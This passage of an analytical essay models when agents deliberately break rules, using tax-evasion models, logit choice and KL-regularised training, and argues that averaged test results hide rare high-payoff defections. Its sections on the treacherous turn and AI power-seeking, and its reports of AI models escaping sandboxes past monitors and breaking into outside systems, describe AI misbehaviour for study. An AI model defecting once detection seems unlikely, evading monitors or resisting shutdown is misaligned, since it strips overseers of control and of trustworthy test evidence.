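The slope of this expression is 0.9G − 18x, which is zero at x = G/20. The agent skips more of the check as G rises, until it skips all of it at G = 20. The penalty for skipping the whole check is the same as before, and only the penalties for partial violations have changed.

| G | Best x, proportional penalty | Best x, rising penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.25 |
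| 9.9 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 10.1 | 1 | 0.505 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

With the rising penalty, the agent no longer switches abruptly, but it also skips at least a little of the check at any positive G, because the penalty for a first small omission is almost zero. This agent is much easier to test. It already skips 5% of the check at G = 1, and a few measurements at low values of G would show the straight line that continues up to G = 20. The agent with the proportional penalty skips none of the check until G = 10, so measurements at low values of G would give no sign of the switch.

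A flat penalty, the same for any violation, also produces a jump. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. He writes, "Marginal costs are necessary to marginal deterrence." An overseer who punishes every breach with dismissal gives the agent a strong reason not to start, but no reason to keep the breach small once the agent has started.

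### Tax evasion as a graded violation

The classic model of a graded violation is about income tax. Sandmo, in *An Evasive Topic*, reviews the model, which Sandmo and Michael Allingham published in 1972. A taxpayer with income W chooses an amount e to hide from the authorities. The tax rate is t. With probability p the authorities discover the hidden income and tax it at a higher penalty rate, θ. The taxpayer's income after tax is

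(1 − t)W + te if the authorities miss it

(1 − t)W − (θ − t)e if they discover it

Hiding one unit of income gains the taxpayer t − pθ on average. A risk-neutral taxpayer therefore hides everything if t is greater than pθ and nothing if t is smaller, as with the proportional penalty.

Allingham and Sandmo assume that the taxpayer is risk-averse, so each extra unit of income is worth less to them than the one before. The condition for hiding any income is still t > pθ, however risk-averse they are. Ueng and Yang (2001) state the general principle that a risk-averse person takes no part of an unfavourable gamble but always takes some part of a favourable one. The degree of risk aversion determines how much of the favourable gamble they take.

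To see the size of the effect, suppose income is 100, the tax rate is 0.3, the penalty rate is 0.6, and the taxpayer's utility is the logarithm of income. Setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives e = 70(1 − 2p)/0.3, up to a maximum of 100.

| Probability of discovery | Hidden by a risk-neutral taxpayer | Hidden by a risk-averse taxpayer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 5 |
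| 0.45 | 100 | 23 |
| 0.40 | 100 | 47 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 93 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 100 |

Both taxpayers start to evade at the same point, but the risk-averse one increases the amount gradually while the other switches abruptly. Risk aversion makes the change gradual only because the taxpayer can choose how much to evade. If an agent with savings of 100 must either run a check or skip it, the same logarithmic utility raises its threshold from 10 to about 29, but the agent still switches all at once.

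The direction of a graded response can be harder to predict than that of a threshold response. In Sandmo's account, a higher tax rate makes hiding income more rewarding, but it also leaves the taxpayer poorer and so less willing to gamble. Evasion could therefore rise or fall.

Critics objected that the model predicts far too much evasion. If the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, as in the table, everyone should hide some income whenever the chance of discovery is below one half, and realistic audit rates are well below 0.10. Sandmo replies that taxpayers act on the probability they perceive, which may be much higher than the true one. Employers in most Western countries also report wages directly to the tax authority, so an employee who hides wages is almost certain to fail. Both replies reasonably keep the calculation and change the numbers in it, but as a result, an outsider who knows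 only the official audit rate can't work out a taxpayer's threshold.

Gradual responses can also come from the rising cost of concealment. Bayer (2004), in *Moral constraints and the evasion of income tax*, describes a German taxpayer who first hides profits from trading shares, which is easy, then moves money abroad to hide interest, and finally tries to collude with a bank, which is very costly. This taxpayer is risk-neutral but still evades gradually. Evading at all also carries a fixed cost, which includes the moral cost of doing something illegal.

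A fixed cost combines the two patterns, producing a jump followed by a gradual increase. In the skipped-check example with the rising penalty, suppose that skipping any part of the check has a fixed cost of 2.25. The best expected gain before that cost is 0.0225G², which reaches 2.25 at G = 10. The agent therefore complies fully while G is below 10, skips half the check as soon as G passes 10, and then skips gradually more until G reaches 20. Because the agent never commits small violations, testers cannot rely on them as a warning.

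### Rules with no price

An absolute prohibition would remove the threshold for switching, but a finite moral cost only raises it. Sandmo extends the tax model by subtracting a term for bad conscience from expected utility. The taxpayer then hides income only if the tax rate exceeds the expected penalty rate by some margin, which Sandmo calls a "conscience tax". The margin is larger for people with a stronger conscience. If skipping a check has a moral cost of 900, the threshold for G rises from 10 to 1,010.

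An agent that treats the rule as absolute doesn't switch at any value of G. It rejects every action that breaks the rule and compares payoffs only among the rest, so it chooses to run the check whether G is 10 or 10 million. It may still forget the check, but its failures are all errors, so a base error rate with multipliers for fatigue and workload describes them well.

A tester can't tell an agent with an absolute rule from one with a very high threshold just by watching them comply. An agent that has run every check at values of G up to 1,000 may have an absolute rule or a moral cost of 900. Grok 4.1 Fast's perfect compliance in the toner experiment by Okamoto and colleagues is just as ambiguous, because the model might have acted differently for $2 million.

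Absolute rules are also hard to apply when the agent isn't sure whether an action breaks them. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a colleague has already run the check. If it refuses to take any chance of breaking the rule, it will have to run the check again, and perhaps a third time in case the second one didn't register. If it accepts a 1% chance but not a 5% chance, it has a threshold for probability instead of payoff. Someone who wanted it to skip the check could then try to convince it that the check had already happened, without changing G.

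### The treacherous turn

A change in the agent's own abilities can also push it over its threshold. With G at 20 and the penalty at 90, the agent defects once its chance of escaping detection exceeds 90/110, or about 0.82. If it gradually gets better at avoiding detection, and that chance rises from 0.80 to 0.83, it switches from always running the check to always skipping it, even though the job, the reward and the penalty stay the same.

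The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this pattern for advanced AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* (excerpted online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*). In a "treacherous turn", an AI cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating without warning and pursues its own goals. The Alignment Forum entry *Treacherous Turn* describes two such thresholds. An agent may become able to take what it wants by force, when it previously did better by trading, or to resist its operators' attempts to shut it down.

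Bostrom imagines that in the years before such a turn, driverless trucks crash and military drones hit the wrong people because of errors of judgment. As the systems get smarter, these accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, and it behaves well there too. The accident record is good evidence about errors. Better judgment lowers an error rate, as better training does in SPAR-H. But the same improvement raises the AI's chance of succeeding if it defects, and researchers cannot tell from a falling accident rate how close that chance is to the threshold.

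Bostrom warns against assuming that an AI will always behave well to ensure its own survival. If it expects its developers to replace it with a system that has the same goals, it might accept being shut down, or even malfunction in a way that leads them to trust its successor too much. Its chance of success is then the chance that its goals will prevail, whether or not it is still running.

A turn can also happen because the AI discovers a new option. In Bostrom's example, an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it can do this only by being helpful, pleasant and profitable. Then it realises it could implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. As with the employee who finds the manager's password, the set of available actions has suddenly grown, so the maximum theorem no longer guarantees that even the AI's best attainable payoff will change continuously.

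The premises of the skipped check also apply to the treacherous turn. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* states some of them explicitly: that trying to take over the world is rational for the AI, that the AI sees a realistic chance of success, and that it estimates that chance fairly accurately. An AI that overestimated its chances would probably try too early and fail visibly. An AI that could gain power in small steps, each riskier than the last, might start with minor violations, as the agent with the rising penalty does. A turn with no warning is most likely when the AI judges its chances well and gains little from partial defection.

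## What mathematical form an incentive factor would need

An incentive factor needs a form that can describe both a sudden jump in the defection rate and a gradual rise. If an agent compares payoffs exactly, its defection rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. Real agents misjudge payoffs, vary from day to day and differ from one another, so their defection rate may instead climb over a range of gains.

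### What the factor has to do

The factor must depend on how much the agent expects to gain by defecting. In the skipped check, where the penalty is 90, an agent offered 8 loses 1.8 on average at the true detection rate of 0.1, but expects to gain 3.1 if it believes the rate is 0.05.

The factor must also switch from favouring compliance to favouring defection as that gain rises through zero. Finally, it must be able to raise a rate from near 0 to near 1. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.999 multiplies the odds by almost a million. SPAR-H's largest single multiplier, 50, would raise a probability of 0.001 only to about 0.048.

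### Logit choice

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the usual solution to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights or sounds was stronger. Their answers followed the difference in intensity but were somewhat random when the difference was small. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If strength means payoff, options worth 3 and 1 are chosen with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

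Goeree and colleagues point out that the rule breaks down when payoffs are negative and that its predictions change when every payoff rises by the same amount. Adding 10 to both payoffs lowers the probability of choosing the better option from 0.75 to 13/24, or about 0.54, although that option is still worth 2 more than the other.

Replacing each payoff with an exponential removes both problems. Let U₁ be the expected payoff from defecting and U₀ the expected payoff from complying. The probability of defection is then

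P = exp(λU₁) / (exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₀))

This is logit choice, and λ is the payoff sensitivity. Writing Δ for the expected gain from defection, U₁ − U₀, the odds are

P / (1 − P) = exp(λΔ)

An incentive factor can therefore multiply the odds, as the multipliers in SPAR-H's corrected formula do. But it is exponential in the payoff, so each extra unit of expected gain multiplies the odds by the same amount. In the skipped check, Δ is 0.9G − 9. The table gives the probability of defection at three sensitivities.

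| G | Expected gain | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | −4.5 | 0.39 | 0.011 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 8 | −1.8 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 9.9 | −0.09 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 10.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.99999998 |

Moving G from 8 to 12 raises the expected gain by 3.6. At a sensitivity of 0.1, this multiplies the odds of defection by about 1.4, a smaller multiplier than most in SPAR-H. At a sensitivity of 1 the multiplier is about 37, and at 10 it is about 4 × 10¹⁵. With infinite sensitivity, the curve becomes the step of an exact maximiser. The same family of curves therefore includes both the graded multiplier and the step, and λ determines where an agent falls between them.

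The sensitivity λ cannot be interpreted without its units. If an analyst switches from dollars to cents, every payoff becomes 100 times larger, so λ must become 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

### Why separate multipliers go wrong

An analyst used to SPAR-H might want separate multipliers for the gain, the detection rate and the penalty. Suppose G is 12, λ is 1, and the overseer doubles the detection rate from 0.1 to 0.2.

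| Penalty | Expected gain at 0.1 | Expected gain at 0.2 | Effect on the odds of defection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 1.8 | −8.4 | Divided by about 27,000 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 7.6 | Divided by about 9 |

The same extra auditing has an effect 3,000 times larger in the first row. An agent that is caught forgoes G and incurs the penalty L, so raising the detection rate by 0.1 lowers the expected gain by 0.1 × (G + L). A detection multiplier measured under small penalties would therefore badly understate the effect of detection under large ones. It is safer to combine all three numbers into one expected gain and compute a single multiplier from that.

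There is an exception in Luce's original rule. Let p be the detection rate, and add the expected penalty, pL, to both payoffs so that neither is negative. Running the check is then worth pL and skipping it is worth (1 − p)G. Goeree and colleagues mention a version of the rule that raises payoffs to a power, which gives

odds = [(1 − p)G / (pL)]ᵏ

This formula splits into separate multipliers for G, p and L, and the odds still equal 1 exactly at the threshold. A large k makes the switch as sharp as needed. However, the formula requires an agent that responds only to the ratio of the stakes, so the agent would be as likely to defect for 12 against a penalty of 90 as for 0.12 against a penalty of 0.90. The formula also stops splitting into separate factors if skipping the check saves effort worth s, because the numerator becomes (1 − p)G + s.

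### Where the randomness comes from

Logit choice follows from a simple account of mistakes. Suppose the agent always takes the action that seems better, and a random disturbance affects how good each action seems. The agent then defects when the difference between the disturbances is smaller than λΔ. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, credits this approach to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in 1927 assumed normally distributed disturbances, which give a similar S-shaped curve called probit. McFadden also reports the exact condition for logit, which is that the disturbances are independent and follow a particular skewed distribution, now usually called the extreme value distribution.

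In this account, mistakes that lose the agent more are rarer. It takes a large disturbance to make the agent skip a check when skipping loses 8.4 on average, but a small one is enough when the average loss is 0.09. With a fixed error rate, both mistakes would be equally likely.

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended the idea to games, in which each player's payoff depends on what the others do. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player chooses with this kind of randomness and correctly allows for it in everyone else. They show that the logit version approaches a standard equilibrium, in which every player maximises exactly, as the errors shrink to zero.

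Goeree and colleagues apply logit choice to an experiment on the prisoner's dilemma. Two players earned 8 each if both cooperated and 3.5 each if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned nothing and the other earned 10. Refusing to cooperate always paid more, yet in later rounds people cooperated 20–25% of the time. Logit choice with a sensitivity of 0.4 predicts about 22%. Goeree and colleagues caution that a sensitivity that fits one experiment may not fit another with different people and payments.

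The theory can also be too flexible. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that it can fit any behaviour in such games unless the modeller makes further assumptions. In an example in the style of Goeree and colleagues, one option pays 1 and the other pays 2, and the worse option has a disturbance of +2 nine times out of ten and −18 otherwise. The agent picks the worse option 90% of the time, even though the disturbance averages zero. Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work rules this out by assuming independent disturbances with the same distribution for every option. Under that assumption, the rate of skipping the check must be one half when the expected gain from skipping is zero, and it can never fall as that gain rises. An agent that skips the check 60% of the time when skipping brings an expected loss would contradict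 the model.

### Keeping lapses out of the incentive factor

Multiplying the odds of the base error rate from reliability analysis by exp(λΔ) moves the threshold. If the base error rate is 0.001 and λ is 1, the probability of a missed check doesn't reach one half until the expected gain is 6.9, which means a G of about 17.7 instead of 10. The product also implies that lapses almost vanish when defection is unattractive. At G = 0 it gives a rate of about 1 in 8 million, but a tired agent can still forget the check on a job where it has nothing to gain by skipping it.

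Lapses and defections need separate terms. Let m be the probability of a lapse, including any multipliers for fatigue or workload. If the agent forgets the check with probability m and otherwise decides by logit choice, then

P(missed check) = m + (1 − m) / (1 + exp(−λΔ))

With m = 0.002 and λ = 1, almost all missed checks are lapses at G = 0 and defections at G = 12. In this formula, time pressure can both multiply m and add to the gain from skipping.

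### The same formula in AI training

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, leads to a closely related formula. Developers often start from a reference model that already writes fluently and subtract a penalty from the new model's reward. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probability distribution differs from the reference model's.

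Consider a prompt with only two possible responses, complying and defecting, which earn rewards r₀ and r₁. The reference model defects with probability q₀, the new model defects with probability q, and β is the weight on the penalty. Training aims to maximise

qr₁ + (1 − q)r₀ − β[q ln(q/q₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))]

At the maximum, the slope with respect to q is zero, which gives

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × exp((r₁ − r₀)/β)

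Training multiplies the reference model's odds by an exponential of the reward difference. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the result for any number of responses. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula applies whether the rewards reflect human preferences or an automatic check of correctness.

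Suppose the reference model defects once in 1,000 times, and defecting raises the reward by 1. If β is 0.5, the trained model defects about 0.7% of the time. If β is 0.2, it defects about 13% of the time, and if β is 0.1, about 96%. 1/β acts as the sensitivity, and the base odds are the reference model's odds of defecting.

Without the KL penalty, the result is a step function. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that maximising reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, however small its lead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how, as β shrinks to zero, the model concentrates on the best responses the reference model could already produce. A response with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero under any multiplier.

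Real training only approximates these optima. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small β can push a model towards a few acceptable outputs instead of the varied mixture the formula predicts.

A deployed model's λ cannot be inferred directly from β, because training reward is not the payoff that an agent perceives in use. Suppose developers train a model on prompts that offer it 5, 12 or 50 for skipping a check, and always reward complying by 1 more than skipping. With β at 0.2, ideal training divides the odds of skipping by about 150 in all three cases, even though the largest offer is ten times the smallest. After training, the model usually receives no reward, and its response to an offer of 500 depends on how it generalises from the prompts it saw.

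The reward may also poorly match what the developers wanted. Korbak and colleagues note that a reward model, which predicts human preferences, is always a proxy, and that a language model can learn to exploit its flaws. They think the trained model is better viewed as a probability distribution updated by training than as an agent choosing the best action. On either view, testers can measure a model's sensitivity to stated payoffs only by varying those payoffs and counting the defections.

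### Rival forms

The simplest alternative is a step function with a background error rate. The agent misses the check with probability m below the threshold and always misses it above the threshold. This may suit an agent that calculates well, but a single completed check above the threshold would refute the model, so the analyst also needs to include a small probability of compliance above the threshold.

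Alternatively, each case could have its own sharp threshold. If the thresholds are normally distributed, the overall rate follows the probit curve. McFadden explains that one person who redraws their preferences before each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed preferences. A tester can't tell the two apart from the overall rate alone, but can do so by giving the same agent the same job many times.

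The next table compares these forms for the skipped check. The normally distributed thresholds have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The ratio rule uses a power of 9, which makes its curve about as steep as the logit curve at G = 10. Only the step includes lapses, at a rate of 0.002.

| G | Step plus lapses | Varying thresholds (probit) | Ratio rule | Logit, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
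| 0 | 0.002 | 0.0000003 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The three smooth curves are hard to tell apart when G is between 8 and 12, but at G = 0 logit predicts about 400 times as many defections as probit, and the ratio rule predicts none. The choice of curve therefore matters little when the data come from near the threshold, but it can largely determine the result when extrapolating from very low gains.

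Risk analysts have also built payoffs into models of deliberate attacks. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, Paté-Cornell and Guikema (2002) start with a base rate, the probability that a group attempts any attack in a given period. They then divide it among the types of attack in proportion to the group's expected utility from each, which is Luce's ratio rule. In one invented example, the base rate is 0.4 and the group's four options have expected utilities of 0.27, 5.6, 8.3 and 12.2. The last option gets slightly under half of the 0.4. Paté-Cornell and Guikema say that analysts who knew the group's preferences for certain could give the best option a probability of 1, so the spread partly represents the analysts' uncertainty.

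This is useful for deciding which target to protect, but it can't supply a threshold for whether an agent attacks at all. If every option became a tenth as attractive, the proportions and the total of 0.4 would stay the same, so the analyst would have to lower the base rate separately.

HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique), which the British engineer Jeremy Williams introduced in the 1980s, includes a multiplier of up to 2 for an incentive to use more dangerous procedures. Williams later added conditions that encourage violations, such as a low perceived chance of getting caught. These multipliers take some account of motive, but a factor of 2 can raise an error rate of 0.003 only to 0.006, whether the incentive is saving five minutes or gaining a million dollars. A separate multiplier for the chance of getting caught also leaves out the size of the penalty.

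### Tests against human attackers

Researchers have tested logit choice on people who play the attacker in security games, where a defender randomly assigns a few guards to many targets. The attacker learns the probability that each target has a guard before picking one. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) used a game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Online workers chose one of eight gates, three of which had guards. They could see the reward and penalty for each gate, and each point was worth one cent.

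About 67% of the choices were for a gate other than the one with the highest expected payoff. Yang and colleagues also measured the distance between the predicted and actual shares of choices for each gate, where 0 is a perfect match. It was 0.76 for exact maximising and about 0.22 for logit choice. The same gate is the most likely choice under both models, so logit was no better at predicting an individual's choice, but it better predicted how choices spread over the other gates.

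That spread matters to a defender because some attackers choose poor targets. In one game, about 10% of the players chose a gate that offered attackers a reward of only 1 and a penalty of 10. Defences based on two models that allow only limited departures from the best choice left this gate almost unguarded, because the models excluded it as a possible choice. Defences based on logit choice did significantly better than those based on exact maximising in six of the seven sets of payoffs.

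In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) replaced the expected payoff in the logit formula with a weighted sum of the probability of a guard, the reward and the penalty. The original version fitted the choices in 8 of 100 sets of payoffs, and the new one fitted 51. The new version's weight on the probability of a guard was −9.85, so raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 0.37, whatever the penalty. Separate multipliers therefore described these players better than a proper calculation of expected payoff did, which is awkward for the argument against such multipliers.

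Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use simple rules of thumb. This is plausible when someone is comparing eight gates for a few cents, but it may not hold when the stakes are much larger or the attacker can calculate. The weights also changed with the setting. With 24 targets instead of eight, the same increase in the probability of a guard would multiply the odds by about 0.22. A weighted sum must also fail in extreme cases, because it predicts that more guards deter attackers even when there is no penalty for getting caught.

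The study also included 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Under the original logit model, their estimated sensitivity was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. An extra point of expected payoff therefore multiplied the odds of choosing a target by about 2.5 for the experts and 2.2 for the workers. The experts were a little closer to exact maximising, but their responses were still far from a step function.

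*Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, a later paper, reports even better predictions from combining the weighted sum with prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh probabilities unevenly.

None of these estimates applies directly to an employee or an AI model. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a sensitivity of 0.55 per point would be 55 per dollar, which implies an implausibly sharp response to differences of even a few dollars. The players probably responded to the number of points rather than their dollar value. They also had to attack something, so the games show how people choose among targets but provide little evidence about when someone who could comply would defect.

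### Finding the threshold from mild tests

Under logit choice, a tester can in principle find an agent's threshold using only gains below it. The log-odds of defection are linear in G, so the defection rates at two low gains determine the line, and the threshold is the value of G where the line crosses zero. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 jobs each at G = 4 and G = 6. The table shows the expected number of defections for agents with different sensitivities, all with a threshold of 10.

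| Sensitivity | Defections at G = 4 | Defections at G = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 63 | 142 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 0 |

A sharper switch is harder to locate with these tests. For the agent with a sensitivity of 0.5, these counts would put the threshold at 10, give or take about 1.6. For the agent with a sensitivity of 2, the tester has almost an even chance of seeing no defections in all 2,000 jobs. A lapse rate of 0.002 would produce about four missed checks, which would hide the one defection that might occur.

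Yang and colleagues' formula for fitting λ has the same problem. With two actions, each job provides Δ²P(1 − P) of information about λ, which becomes tiny when P is close to 0. Even if the tester already knows that the threshold is 10 and runs 1,000 jobs at G = 5, the standard error of the estimated sensitivity is about 0.07 when the true sensitivity is 1, but about 0.6 when it is 2.

Several kinds of agent could produce a record with no defections. If nobody defects in 1,000 jobs at G = 6, the defection rate there is probably below 0.003. The agent could then have a sensitivity of 1 and a threshold of 12.5 or more, or a sensitivity of 10 and a threshold as low as 6.6. A million jobs without a defection at G = 6 would raise the minimum threshold at a sensitivity of 10 only to about 7.4, whereas 1,000 such jobs at G = 8 would raise it to 8.6.

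## Why averages over conditions hide rare defections with high payoffs

A tester who offers the same gain on every job knows which condition the results describe. In ordinary work the gains vary, and most reliability figures combine results across them. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 jobs offer the agent a gain of 2 for skipping the check, and one offers 1,000. The agent compares payoffs exactly and its threshold is still 10, so it runs the check on the 9,999 jobs and skips it on the one that offers 1,000.

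### Averaging the conditions

The mean gain is (9,999 × 2 + 1,000) / 10,000, or about 2.1. An analyst who puts this figure into the model gets an expected gain from defection of 0.9 × 2.1 − 9 = −7.1, and predicts that the agent never defects.

The mean can also mislead in the other direction. If one job in 100 offers 1,000 and the rest offer 2, the mean gain is about 12. The same analyst would predict that the agent skips every check, but it skips only 1% of them.

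In both cases the analyst averages the gains and then works out the response. The correct order is to work out the response at each gain and then average the responses. The order makes no difference if the response is a straight line, but a step is very far from one. Where the response curves upwards, the response at the average gain is lower than the average response, and where it curves downwards it is higher (Jensen's inequality).

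Averaging causes less trouble with SPAR-H's multipliers. If a tenth of all jobs are done under high stress, with a multiplier of 2, and the rest have a multiplier of 1, the mean multiplier is 1.1. Multiplying a base error rate of 0.001 by 1.1 gives 0.0011, which is exactly the average error rate, because the plain product is proportional to the multiplier.

### Averaging the outcomes

A tester can avoid the mistake by drawing jobs at random and counting the skipped checks. The true rate is 1 in 10,000, so the chance that 3,000 random jobs include no defection is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 74%. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about 30,000 jobs.

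Even if a sample of 3,000 jobs includes the defection, it could go unnoticed among the six or so lapses expected at a rate of 0.002, unless somebody looked at what the agent gained from each missed check.

A record with no failures does still limit how high the failure rate can be. Let r be the true rate and n the number of jobs. The chance of a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the rate at which a clean record becomes a 5% event, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

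n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean jobs, the upper bound is about 0.001. If the true rate were higher, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. Saying that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.001 would be a stronger claim, and would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

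The bound is correct in the example, since the true rate of 0.0001 is below 0.001. But an agent that always defects on the most tempting job in every thousand would also have a rate of 0.001. If high-payoff jobs are a share w of the total, the defection rate among them could still be as high as 3/(nw) after n clean random jobs, or 1 if that is smaller. With w = 0.0001, the tester needs more than 30,000 clean random jobs before the bound for that group falls below 1.

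The rule requires independent random draws from the same mixture of jobs that the agent will face later, though the jobs can differ in their chance of failure. Suppose the tester writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times. An agent that compares payoffs exactly will do the same thing every time it repeats a scenario, so the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials, and the bound is about 0.1 instead of 0.001.

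Someone must also notice each failure. In a sandbox test by the UK's AISI, a monitor checked a model's actions but could not read its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. If a tester's monitor missed 45% of defections, the bound after 3,000 apparently clean jobs would be 3/(3,000 × 0.55), or about 0.0018. The adjustment may have to grow, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on this work, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

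*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Under the rule, demonstrating that rate only from flights without a catastrophic error would take about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to rely on knowledge of how the parts fail, as well as on error counts.

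### Cases that nobody can stage

If a test offers only gains of 2, running more jobs will not reveal the defection. A tester might leave out the gain of 1,000 because it would be illegal or too expensive to offer, because the agent might recognise the offer as fake, or, often, because nobody has thought of it.

Some conditions come up only by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet, a condition the testers had not planned to test.

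The same report shows how much a failure rate depends on its denominator. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. After finding a fourth incident in a set this scan had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, deliberately including many unrelated to security. That search found the same four incidents and no others as severe, a rate of 1 in 120 million. All four came from tests built by a single partner, so even the rate of 1 in 47,000 may average over many runs in which nothing similar could have happened.

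AISI's security test of Claude Mythos 5 had a much narrower denominator, and unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. The denominator explains only part of the gap between one in five and 1 in 120 million, because the models and incidents also differ. But someone who knew only the smaller figure could not have anticipated the larger one.

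### Weighting failures by what they cost

Counting failures also weights them all equally. Suppose the overseer loses 100 from a missed check on an ordinary job and 1,000,000 from one on the job where the agent gains 1,000. Over 10,000 jobs, the overseer loses about 2,000 from about 20 lapses and 1,000,000 from the single defection. The defection therefore accounts for about 5% of the missed checks but 99.8% of the loss.

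The true expected loss is about 100 per job. Multiplying the average failure rate (0.0021) by the loss from a missed check, averaged over all jobs (about 200), gives an estimate of only 0.42 per job.

Multiplying the failure rate by the average cost gives the exact expected loss for an agent that only lapses, because it forgets the check no more often on expensive jobs than on cheap ones. Its failure rate is 0.002 and the average cost is still 200, so the expected loss is 0.4. For the agent that also defects, the same estimate is too low by a factor of about 240, because its failures coincide with the largest losses.

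A defection can benefit the agent greatly without harming the overseer much. An agent might save a lot of effort by skipping a slow check on a harmless job, and doing so rarely would hardly affect the total loss. The problem is worst when the agent gains what the overseer loses, as with the diverted payment.

Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety score for AI agents. They give each task in which the agent breaks a rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, according to its worst violation. They then multiply the probability of a violation by the average weight and subtract the result from 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the other 1%, and averaging would obscure that harm.

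That agent's safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits only the mildest violations, on 4% of its tasks, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, also 0.99. The scores match because the scale counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as the mildest. If the worst violation causes a loss of 1,000,000 and the mildest a loss of 100, the expected loss per task is 10,000 for the first agent and 4 for the second. A severity weight prevents this masking only if it can grow as large as the loss does.

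### Smooth curves from sharp switches

Pooling can turn sharp thresholds into a smooth curve, as with Becker's total number of offences. Suppose a company runs the same job at five sites. The penalty for skipping a check is 90 at every site, but the sites detect skipped checks at different rates.

| Detection rate at the site | Threshold for G |
| --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 3.75 |
| 0.07 | 6.8 |
| 0.10 | 10 |
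| 0.13 | 13.4 |
| 0.16 | 17.1 |

If every agent compares payoffs exactly and the sites are equally busy, the company-wide rate of skipped checks is 20% at G = 5, 40% at G = 8, 60% at G = 12 and 80% at G = 15. At G = 8, two sites skip every check and the other three skip none. But the averages look like a gradual response on a chart, so a manager who saw only them might expect every site to skip about 40% of its checks and add auditors everywhere. Raising the detection rate to 0.10 at the two sites that skip checks would end the skipping at G = 8, while extra auditors at the other three would have no effect.

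Psychologists encountered this problem with learning curves. When researchers average the performance of many animals over repeated trials, the curve usually climbs steadily and then levels off. But if each animal learns all at once, with a probability of 0.1 on each trial, the share that have learned after n trials is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% after five trials, 65% after 10 and 88% after 20. The average would be identical if every animal improved gradually along that same curve.

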